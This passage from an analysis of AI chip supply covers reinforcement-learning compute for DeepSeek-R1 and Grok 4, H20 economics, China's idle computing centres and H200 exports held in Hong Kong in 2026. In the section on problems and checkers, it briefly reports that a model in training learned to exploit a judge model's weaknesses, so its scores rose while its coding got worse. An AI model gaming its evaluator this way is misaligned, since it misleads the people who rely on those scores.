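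Very large models make the generators less independent. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, but the eight H800s in a server hold 640, so each copy has to be split across at least two servers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need at least two servers of H200s. Servers that share a copy need fast links between them, but two servers are much easier to connect than a cluster of thousands.

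### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published the cost of R1 in the supplement to a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. R1's training also used worked examples.

| Stage | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s | 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
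| Creating worked examples | – | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s | about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. It excludes V3 itself, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on its old A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

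DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, 25 days later. Its engineers had the base model before its release, so developing R1 could have taken longer than 25 days. But V3's knowledge ends in July 2024 and its pre-training took 54 days, so the base model can't have been ready before late August. Going from the base model to R1 therefore took between 12 days, the chip time of the two runs, and about five months.

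More chips would have shortened the runs only up to a point. DeepSeek's charts show about 10,000 training steps for R1-Zero. For a smaller, 32-billion-parameter version, the generators wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and the trainers used each batch for 16 steps. If R1-Zero worked the same way, it went through 625 rounds of about 19 minutes each. The smaller version's answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. At 138 tokens a second, the speed DeepSeek measured for V4.1 Flash in 2026, a chip takes four minutes to write an answer of that length. Unless rounds overlapped, even unlimited chips could have cut R1-Zero's eight days only to about two.

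DeepSeek's system used the same 512 chips for every phase, rather than the split described above. They wrote the answers, scored some of them with a second model and then updated the weights. After each phase, the software moved that phase's model out of the chips' memory to make room for the next. This suits a small, uniform cluster, but a developer who wants to add mismatched or distant chips needs separate generators.

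In 2026, DeepSeek also post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, a tiny cluster compared with those used for frontier pre-training. But post-training includes more than RL, so this is weaker evidence than R1 of how RL uses chips.

### Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch announcement of 9 July, describes RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, with over ten times as much compute as earlier runs. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, takes the comparison to be with the RL of Grok 3. The announcement gives no chip-hours. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, reads a chart in the launch video as showing RL compute equal to pre-training compute.

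If Grok 4's RL run used the roughly 200 million chip-hours cited for Grok 3, it would have occupied all 200,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or six weeks. This estimate is inferred from a chart and a second-hand figure, and it is hard to reconcile with another claim from the launch. R&D World quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation. If Grok 3's RL used a tenth of its pre-training compute, and Grok 4 used about as much compute as Grok 3 for pre-training and the same amount again for RL, Grok 4's total was only about 1.8 times Grok 3's.

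The time between base model and release varied a lot:

| Model | Starting point | Time to release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | V3 released, 26 December 2024 | 25 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | V3's base model ready, late August 2024 at the earliest | up to 5 months |
| Grok 3's reasoning version | Grok 3 finishes pre-training, early January 2025 | about 6 weeks |
| Grok 4 | Grok 3 finishes pre-training, early January 2025 | 6 months |
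| Grok 4 | all 200,000 chips installed, early February 2025 | 5 months |

The rows for Grok 4 depend on the assumption that xAI built it on Grok 3's base model or a close relative. The announcement suggests this but doesn't state it. Grok 3 took five and a half months from the day its 100,000 chips were online, so concentrating on RL hardly shortened the wait for Grok 4.

xAI had other work to do in those months. It rebuilt its training software and methods, which it says made training six times as efficient, and collected new problems in many subjects outside maths and code. It is hard to tell how much of this came before the run and how much overlapped with it. Once a developer has that machinery, RL can follow pre-training almost at once. When a later Grok base model with 1.5 trillion parameters finished training, Musk posted that RL would begin in a few days, according to the archive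 Backlist.

### Scattered and unequal generators

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, tested how far apart the generators can be. For INTELLECT-2, it kept the trainers in one cluster and let volunteers anywhere generate answers on whatever chips they had. It started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and completed several runs within two weeks.

In the two main runs, Jaghouar and colleagues sent out 62 gigabytes of new weights per round, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits a second. In the first run, the first batch of answers came back about ten minutes later, and after 22 minutes there were enough to train on. A training round also took about 22 minutes, so the trainers rarely waited. In smaller tests, results were as good with a lag of four steps as with none.

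Larger models take longer to send. V3's 671 gigabytes would take two and a half hours at INTELLECT-2's speed, but nine minutes over a dedicated line of 10 gigabits a second. Such a line has a tiny fraction of the capacity that synchronous pre-training needs. A company with chips in several cities could therefore use one site for pre-training or weight updates and the others as generators, without buying much extra fibre.

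The model improved only slightly. Its score on a 2024 high-school maths contest rose from 76.6 to 78.8, and on the 2025 contest from 64.8 to 64.9. Coding improved by 1.7 points, while the score for following instructions fell by 1.9, probably because all the training problems were maths and code. Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with RL, which left less to gain. Jaghouar and colleagues also found it less stable to train than a similar model without that earlier RL, and suspect that each round of RL makes a model harder to train. A buyer who kept using new chips to improve one old base model would run into the same problem.

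RL is also sensitive to small numerical differences between generators and trainers. The trainers compare the probability the model now gives each token with its probability when the generator wrote it, but the two groups of chips run different kernels, which round differently. Khatri and colleagues switched the model's last layer from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, and in one set of tests this raised the estimated ceiling on problems solved from 52% to 61%. Jaghouar and colleagues found the generators' probabilities too unreliable and recalculated them all on the training cluster. They also had to turn off PyTorch's compiler because it made training collapse in its later stages, probably due to one faulty kernel.

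Nearly all of these tests used Nvidia software. A fleet in which Ascend chips generate answers and H200s update the weights would probably have larger differences. It would have to recalculate the probabilities on the H200s in the same way, which takes some computing time but removes most of the problem.

### Were H20s useful for RL?

Nvidia's H20 does only 15% as much arithmetic as an H200, but its memory is large and fast. It has 96 gigabytes, which it can read at 4.0 terabytes a second, according to Built In. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, the chip analyst Lennart Heim explains that the export rules didn't limit memory speed, so Nvidia raised it as far as it could.

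Memory speed matters because a chip has to read the model's weights for every token it writes and does only a multiplication and an addition with each weight. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, nearly 20% more than the H100's roughly 3.35. That agrees with ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, which reports that the H20 produces 20% more tokens a second at peak. A Chinese writer quoted in Asia Times mistakenly gives the H100's speed as 4.8 terabytes a second, which is the H200's, and so concludes that the H20 has slower memory than the H100.

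R1 drew attention to the H20 because it made generating model outputs a visible part of training. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that chips built for running models had become critical to developing them, for RL and for producing synthetic training data. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes observers who concluded from R1 that the controls should cover such chips too. Twenty former security officials and experts agreed in a letter, quoted in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*, that called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". Nvidia replied that restricting the chip had only hurt American companies, as Morales reports in *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*. This reply concerns the policy's effect and doesn't address whether the chip is good for RL.

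The crux is how many answers a chip writes at once. A chip can read each weight once and use it for a whole group of answers, so the arithmetic grows with the size of the group while the reading of weights stays the same. For weights stored in 8-bit format, at peak speeds:

- An H20 takes as long to read a weight as to use it for about 37 answers.
- An H200 reaches that point at about 206 answers.

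The second advantage ChinaTalk cites for the H20, 25% less delay per token, holds when the chip generates small batches of answers. With larger batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck and the H20 falls behind. The delay matters to a person waiting for a chatbot but not in an RL run, and developers usually generate batches as large as memory allows. Long answers partly restore the H20's advantage, because for every new token the chip also has to read back stored data about earlier tokens, separately for each answer.

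An RL run on 10,000 H200s might use 8,000 to generate answers and 2,000 to update the weights. Replacing the 8,000 generators would take 9,600 H20s if memory speed is the limit, or about 53,000 if arithmetic speed is. Real workloads fall somewhere between. Even near the upper end, a company that already owns H20s gains by using them as generators, because this frees H200s for pre-training.

This evidence comes from chip specifications and inference tests. R1, the best-documented Chinese RL run, used H800s rather than H20s. The strongest sign that laboratories valued H20s is indirect. The Information reported in 2025 that a shortage of them had contributed to the delay of DeepSeek's R2.

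### How much compute RL can absorb

The evidence suggests that gains from RL do not stay steady as compute grows, so the owner of an old base model may not be able to use a whole inflow of chips productively at once.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on RL experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and maths problems. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that improvement follows an S-shaped curve:

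gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute spent, C_mid is the amount that yields half of the maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of comparisons, B was about 2. At that value, twice C_mid yields 80% of the maximum gain, four times yields 94%, and ten times yields 99%, so extra chips beyond that point add almost nothing.

The curve is predictable, so a developer can use a short run to judge whether a longer one is worth the chips. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run to forecast its result at 100,000, and the forecast was close.

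Changes to the training setup can raise the ceiling. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a better final model. Larger batches, a natural use for extra generators, also improved the final model. The size of the base model mattered most. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

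Ord looks at returns across generations of commercial models. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show the score on a maths contest rising from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. Giving the finished model 100 times more compute to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%. RL compute therefore has to grow by about twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so matching 100 times more answering compute takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. Ord finds the same slope in the charts for o3, o1's successor.

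Early RL could still be scaled up with little extra compute because it started so small. Ord gives the example of RL growing tenfold from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, which raises the total by less than a tenth. Once RL equals pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks this ends the period of scaling with little extra compute, and estimates that RL alone would need a million times more compute to match the jump between two generations of GPT.

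Ord's figure of a million is the least certain, because it combines several rough estimates. The slope is better supported, although OpenAI removed the numbers from o1's horizontal axes and most of the evidence comes from maths tests. A more basic objection is that developers will improve reinforcement learning as well as scale it up. xAI's sixfold gain in efficiency and the higher ceiling from 32-bit numbers both support this. But researchers need time to find better methods, so these improvements do little for a buyer in the first weeks after chips are delivered.

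With a large inflow of chips, RL on a base model the size of V3 would soon reach Ord's threshold, where it has used as much compute as pre-training. V3's pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, which 100,000 H200s, with the same peak speed as H800s, could supply in 27 hours. For a base model the size of Grok 3's, the threshold is about 200 million chip-hours, or 83 days on the same cluster. To use a large inflow for long before reaching the threshold, a company therefore needs a large base model, which a company that was short of chips is unlikely to have.

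### Problems and checkers

RL also needs a supply of problems at the right level of difficulty. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues saw no improvement until they kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. As the model improves, it runs out of suitable problems, and extra chips are then mostly used to repeat old ones.

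Writing new problems with reliable checkers takes people's time. Some can be made automatically, but subjects without a clear right answer need another model as judge, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. DeepSeek saw this when it used a judge that rated helpfulness. The judge's scores kept rising during training while the model got worse at programming contests.

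Checking also uses ordinary processors. The checker for a coding problem has to run the model's program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. According to DeepSeek's supplement, rule-based checking was slow enough that engineers ran it alongside generation to hide the delay. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a later Prime Intellect model, devotes a section to a purpose-built sandbox system. If a buyer receives only accelerators, its checkers may not keep up.

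### Can an inflow take effect in weeks?

R1's two runs, which took 12 days in total, are probably the best evidence that RL turns new chips into a better model within weeks. But DeepSeek used 512 H800s for them and already owned at least 2,048. R1 therefore shows that RL can be quick, but not that a large delivery of chips makes it quicker. Grok 4 is the one documented case where RL reportedly filled a very large cluster, and it was released five months after the last chips arrived.

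A buyer with a powered hall, a good base model, a working RL system and enough problems to train on could still be fast. If it matched xAI's 19 days from the first rack to the start of training and then R1's 12 days, it would have a new model after about a month, not counting final tests. At the pace of Grok 3's reasoning version, which took six weeks including testing, it would take two months. The 90-day pre-training run on 100,000 H200s would take five months, including the same 19 days at the start and xAI's six weeks of later stages. These totals combine the best times from different companies, and no single company has shown all of them.

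The month of training also produces a modest update. A run of R1's size needs 512 chips, and most companies that receive 100,000 could already have found that many. The inflow helps more by letting them do many such runs at once. With 100,000 chips, they could do 195, each testing a different method or set of problems. Some would fail, and researchers would need weeks to read the results and combine what worked, but a laboratory that previously had chips for two or three runs at a time could finish a year's planned experiments much sooner.

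Meanwhile the company can prepare a larger base model. If separate servers handle answer generation and training, the first servers to arrive can generate answers for the old model's reinforcement learning while technicians finish the network, then move to pre-training when the cluster is ready. This would not delay pre-training.

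## China's idle computing centres

xAI, Meta and DeepSeek each trained a well-known model on the chips they bought. From 2023, Chinese local governments, state-owned firms and private investors also bought large numbers of AI chips, for data centres that officials call intelligent computing centres. Few of these owners had a model of their own to train, and many of the chips did little work in 2024 and 2025.

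### The building wave

In 2021 China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), announced "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme to build data centres in western regions with cheap energy to serve the eastern cities. The NDRC estimated the cost at up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* After ChatGPT's release, companies rushed to stockpile chips and build halls for them. The government encouraged this, and the industry ministry (MIIT) set targets for 2023 to 2025 in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. State investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters review of procurement documents (Malay Mail, 2025).

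Estimates of the number of centres vary widely. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation, reports more than 500 announced by 2024 and at least 150 completed. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) mentions a plan for 50 by 2025 and an estimate that 70 were already under construction. The sources probably define "intelligent computing centre" differently.

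The builders included Huawei, the state telecoms companies and many investors with no background in AI. They used both Nvidia and Chinese chips. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, reports that Chinese makers supplied more than 820,000 of the 2.7 million AI chips sold in China in 2024. That was about 30%, twice their share in 2023. Most owners planned to rent their clusters to companies that wanted to train models.

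### How much stood idle

The published figures mostly concern the share of a centre's capacity that customers use. That is separate from utilisation in a training job.

The Star's *Tech war* (2024), an article on the glut of AI data centres, cites a government research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their CPU capacity. This figure doesn't measure the use of AI chips, which can be busy while the CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server, are nearly idle.

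AIwire repeats a claim from Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused in early 2025. Four unnamed people told Reuters in July 2025 that 20% to 30% was in use. The two figures are consistent, but neither is backed by a published measurement, and both may come from the same industry talk.

CAICT gives no national average, but it says that use varied widely and that centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms had the most room to improve. It also reports that a centre in Ningbo has had more than 80% of its capacity in use since it opened in January 2023, and that one in the small city of Lichuan passed 80% within three months.

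Rented chips can still sit idle. Wang and Yang (2026) interviewed Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, in *九章云极董事长方磊：从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*. He said that most customers, apart from developers of large models, rarely use more than 20% of their GPUs' capacity in a single line of business. Fang sells computing by the amount consumed, so he benefits if customers think that renting whole chips is wasteful. If his figure and Reuters' 30% both applied to one centre, and the 30% was the share of chips rented out, only 6% of the centre's capacity would be in use.

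### Why customers stayed away

Most of the centres were too small to pre-train a large model. CAICT says that pre-training a model with more than 100 billion parameters takes a cluster of 10,000 high-end chips, while centres of around 100 PFLOPS can serve models or adapt smaller ones. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of one H200 at 16-bit precision, so a 100-PFLOPS centre has the peak speed of about 100 H200s. CAICT's requirement is too strict, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, but even that cluster was 20 times as fast as a 100-PFLOPS centre.

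Many centres were also far from their customers. Electricity for computing centres in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. But energy is only about a tenth of a training cluster's cost by IFP's figures, so halving the electricity price saves about 5% of the total, roughly what a centre loses if its chips sit idle for three weeks a year.

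The government wanted data from the western sites to reach users within 20 milliseconds by 2025. A project manager told Reuters that many sites missed this target, while CAICT says the links between the main hubs had largely met it. Both can be true, because a remote centre may have a poor connection to its nearest hub. The delay matters little for pre-training, which has no users waiting for answers, and only somewhat for chatbots, since DeepSeek's service takes about 277 milliseconds to produce its first token. The centres' distance from experienced engineers may have hurt them more than the network delay.

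Even at a suitable site, an operator has to make the cluster work. Data Center Knowledge reports that Chinese investigations found poor design and a lack of skills for complex AI work. AIwire describes firms with little AI expertise that wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. The same project manager told Reuters that many builders assumed government bodies and state companies would become their customers. The chips added to the difficulty, because a customer with CUDA code can't simply rent Ascends, and a centre with both Nvidia and Ascend chips can rarely offer them as one cluster.

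Demand for training also fell. More than 140 companies registered to build large models in 2024, and only about 10% were still active at the end of the year. AIwire and Sixth Tone attribute much of the collapse to DeepSeek-R1, which small companies could adapt instead of training their own models. But The Star and Data Center Knowledge were already reporting a glut in the autumn of 2024, a few months before R1's release, so R1 probably made an existing surplus worse.

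### The plans for 115,000 Nvidia chips

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on official approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China. Local governments there had approved 39 centres in the last quarter of 2024, with more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s in total. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts about 80,500 of these in a single state-owned centre in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* adds that Bloomberg confirmed a construction site there, and that the centres were meant to let companies such as DeepSeek train language models.

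Yiwu would have been an exception among the public centres. With 80,500 H200s at 40% utilisation, a 90-day run would produce about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Grok 3's training compute. The computers would need about 112 megawatts if they used as much power per chip as Colossus. The other 38 sites would average only about 900 chips each. In one of the larger plans, according to The Decoder, the energy company Nyocor wanted to install about 2,000 H100s and lease them to Infinigence AI, which sells computing power.

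The United States had banned sales of both chips to China, and the documents didn't explain how the owners would get them. American officials doubted that China could obtain so many, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Nvidia warned that data centres built on smuggled products don't work well at scale.

There seems to be no public evidence that the chips ever arrived. Reuters found that most of the 12.4 billion yuan of state money invested in computing centres in the first part of 2025 went to Xinjiang, so construction probably continued. H200 licences offered a legal way to buy advanced chips from January 2026, but nobody has publicly linked those licences to these projects. The approvals are good evidence of what local governments wanted, but not of how many chips they had.

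### Pooling and reselling the capacity

The government responded by restricting new projects and trying to sell the capacity it already had. The NDRC reviewed the sector in 2025 and barred local governments from small computing projects. It also wanted developers to show a purchase agreement and a minimum level of use before building. Over 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

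The industry ministry worked with the three state telecoms companies on a national cloud service to sell spare capacity. Chen Yili of CAICT said that users would only have to specify how much computing and network capacity they need, and could ignore which chips supply it. That is realistic for customers running a finished model, but training a new one still requires kernels that suit the chips.

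Several platforms are already running. The table converts their rated capacity, and that of single centres, into H200s of the same peak speed, assuming that all the ratings are for 16-bit arithmetic:

| Centre or pool | Rated PFLOPS | Equivalent H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan's AI computing centre | 400 | 400 |
| Wuxi's city platform, 20 centres | 3,555 | 3,600 |
| China Mobile's centre in Harbin | 6,930 | 7,000 |
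| Shanghai's platform, July 2025 | over 18,000 | 18,200 |
| National platform, end of 2025 | 110,000 | 111,000 |

*Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) reports that Shanghai's platform had connected 15 providers. CAICT notes that some of the platform's capacity is in Xinjiang and Hunan. Wuxi's platform had served 17 companies and sold 24 million yuan worth of computing, a small market for 20 centres.

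The national figure comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration gains* (2026), which says the platform monitors 1,129 facilities. The platform's nominal capacity exceeds that of 100,000 H200s, but it covers only about 7% of China's AI computing capacity at the time. If every monitored facility contributed equally, each would supply the equivalent of about 100 H200s. A scheduler can distribute many small jobs across these sites but can't combine them into one cluster.

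Telecoms companies have tested training a single model across separate sites. China Unicom reports that a job spread over 300 kilometres kept more than 95% of the computing power of a single cluster, and China Mobile reports over 98% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Both relied on fast dedicated links, which few small centres have.

### Did the shortage of 2026 fill the halls?

Demand for computing rose quickly after the glut. By the end of March 2026, China's AI services were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024, according to Global Times. Global Times' *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* cites an industry ministry figure that 71.4% of the country's computing capacity was in use in June. The ministry's figure is far above Reuters' 20% to 30%, but it covers all kinds of computing facilities, so it can't show how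 far the AI centres had recovered.

The supply of AI computing also grew, reaching 2,592 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). China had 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. These are large enough for a serious training run, unlike most of the centres from the first wave.

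ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that data centres in western China still stood idle and that operators struggled to sell their capacity. In November, a Shanghai computing executive said that China had a surplus and a shortage at the same time, according to Prime's *Китайский рынок вычислительных мощностей сталкивается со структурным дисбалансом* (2026). He blamed mismatches in the type of chip, the time and the place. In the same report, a Tencent executive said demand was growing three times as fast as supply. The shortage has probably filled the large, well-run clusters and left many of the small remote ones with spare capacity.

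Other data centres had space but too few chips. World Journal's *中國資料中心容量世界第二 僅次美國* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that China has more than 24 gigawatts of finished data centres, and a July Goldman Sachs report that tenants were filling new space slowly, partly because chips were scarce. If a tenth of that capacity were empty, that would be 2.4 gigawatts, more than the 1.7 to 1.95 gigawatts that a million H200s need at the grid connection. Ordinary data centres may lack the cooling for AI racks, but China would at least have many more finished buildings for a chip inflow in 2026 than it had in 2023.

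Sixth Tone compares the unused centres to the "dark fibre" that American companies laid in the 1990s, much of which sat unused until later internet companies needed it. The comparison suits the buildings and power lines but fits the chips poorly, because the H100's median frontier life ends less than four years after Nvidia announced it. When demand recovered in 2026, the first wave's H100s were near that age.

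### Microsoft's chips without power

Microsoft also had chips it couldn't use, in its case because it had nowhere to plug them in. In a podcast interview in late 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that power was a bigger problem than a computing surplus, and that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in" (Techzine, *Satya Nadella*). Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) quotes him adding that this was already his problem and that he lacked "warm shells", which are buildings that already have power and the other infrastructure chips need.

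Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting or where, so the size of the backlog is unknown. He also had a reason to blame power, since investors worry more about a company that has bought too many chips than about one waiting for electricity. But his account fits the one-to-two-year lead time for a data centre. Some of Microsoft's chips sat in storage even though the company had money, customers and experienced engineers.

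### What the successful cases leave out

xAI took seven and a half months from its first chips to Grok 3, and DeepSeek at least 14 months from its H800s to V3. Researchers know these times because both companies released a model that people wanted to study. A local computing centre whose chips sit idle publishes no technical report. An average of the documented cases therefore describes buyers who succeeded, and it is too optimistic for buyers in general. Statisticians call this selection bias.

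Suppose 100,000 H200s arrive, with 40,000 going to an experienced developer and 1,000 to each of 60 local centres. The developer can complete the 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 225 days. If the local centres keep a quarter of their chips busy, 15,000 work on small jobs and 45,000 sit idle. In total, 60% of the delivered chips never take part in a frontier run, so the median delay between a chip's arrival and its use in frontier training is infinite. A researcher who saw only the finished model would miss this and conclude that the inflow took about seven and a half months to have an effect, plus the time for installation and post-training.

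The bias also exists within successful companies. DeepSeek, for example, has published nothing about its reported failure to train R2 on Ascend chips. Published accounts may therefore leave out months of failed attempts.

The idle centres are too pessimistic a guide if a few experienced companies receive most of the chips. ByteDance had engineers, users and large clusters before any new delivery, unlike a local government with 1,000 chips and no customers. The correction for selection bias therefore depends on who gets the chips, and it is largest when hundreds of small buyers share them.

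## The H200 chips held in Hong Kong in 2026

In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story that cites two people familiar with the matter. The United States had approved large sales to Chinese buyers that year, but the Chinese government was letting only small batches into the mainland. The H200s had plenty of customers, unlike the chips in many of China's idle computing centres, which had none.

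### Licences from Washington

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department published its rule in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026, and Financial Express (2026) summarises the conditions. Sellers had to show that exports wouldn't use up production capacity that American customers needed, and buyers had to screen their own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25% tariff if they entered the country on their way to China. Shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

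*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates this limit at about 890,000 chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) gives a range of 787,000 to one million. Nvidia could have supplied nearly all of that quickly, since by IFP's count it had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March.

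The licences became public on 19 November 2026 in a press release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. That is almost exactly IAPS's estimate of the limit. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the main entries, from tables dated 11 May:

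| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | – |
| DiDi, a ride-hailing company | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou, a video app | – | 75,000 |

The AMD chip figures for ByteDance and Tencent refer to licences for their subsidiaries. The entries add up to 572,000, so other buyers must account for about 307,000. All the approved transactions had the status "Approved, not shipped".

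### Small batches from Beijing

IFP notes that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. The Chinese government authorised about 400,000 of them for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the companies didn't place firm purchase orders, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary on the H200. Each purchase still needed separate approval from the NDRC, China's state planner. Beijing also considered requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order.

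The US State Department also delayed licences in February by pushing for tighter terms. In early March Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Beijing, and gave the factory capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said later that month that production would restart.

By May, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the number of licensed buyers was growing that month.

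The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* cites a Financial Times report that the two companies had each received roughly 10,000 H200s, together 5% of the 400,000 that Beijing had authorised in January. Regulators wanted most of the remaining licensed chips to stay off the mainland and directed the buyers to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border.

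On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier during a board investigation, and Congress was paying more attention to chip smuggling. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* quotes a market strategist who thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. But Nvidia may simply be retiring an old product. Kress told CNBC that it no longer ships the H200 anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. By IFP's count, combined sales of the H100 and H200 had already fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Still, a company with many unsold chips would normally try to sell them before retiring the product.

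American policy hasn't changed since. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't expect any change, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. He said China has ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own chip industry, according to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*. On 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had lobbied hardest for the exports. The board kept a new committee on national security and export controls, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*, so his return doesn't necessarily mean shipments will resume.

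### How many chips reached the mainland

Nobody has published a total, but Nvidia's revenue gives a rough ceiling. The Straits Times reports $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the price IFP gives for Chinese buyers, about $27,000 per H200, that would be about 89,000 chips if all the revenue came from H200s. Nvidia hasn't said what share came from them.

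Reuters' source said in November that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. The mainland total is therefore probably between 20,000 (counting only ByteDance and Tencent) and 90,000 (assuming every chip sold in the quarter crossed the border). Intermediaries also brought in small quantities by indirect routes.

Most of the chips in Hong Kong probably still belonged to Nvidia or its partners. By the same arithmetic, 600,000 H200s at $27,000 each would have brought Nvidia about $16 billion, nearly seven times what it reported. In August the Financial Times had put Nvidia's own stock of H200s, built mainly for Chinese customers, at around 500,000.

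The figure of 600,000 is harder to reconcile with the licences. At least 300,000 of the 879,000 approvals were for AMD chips, which leaves at most about 579,000 for Nvidia. Later licences could explain the difference, or the two unnamed people may have overestimated slightly.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

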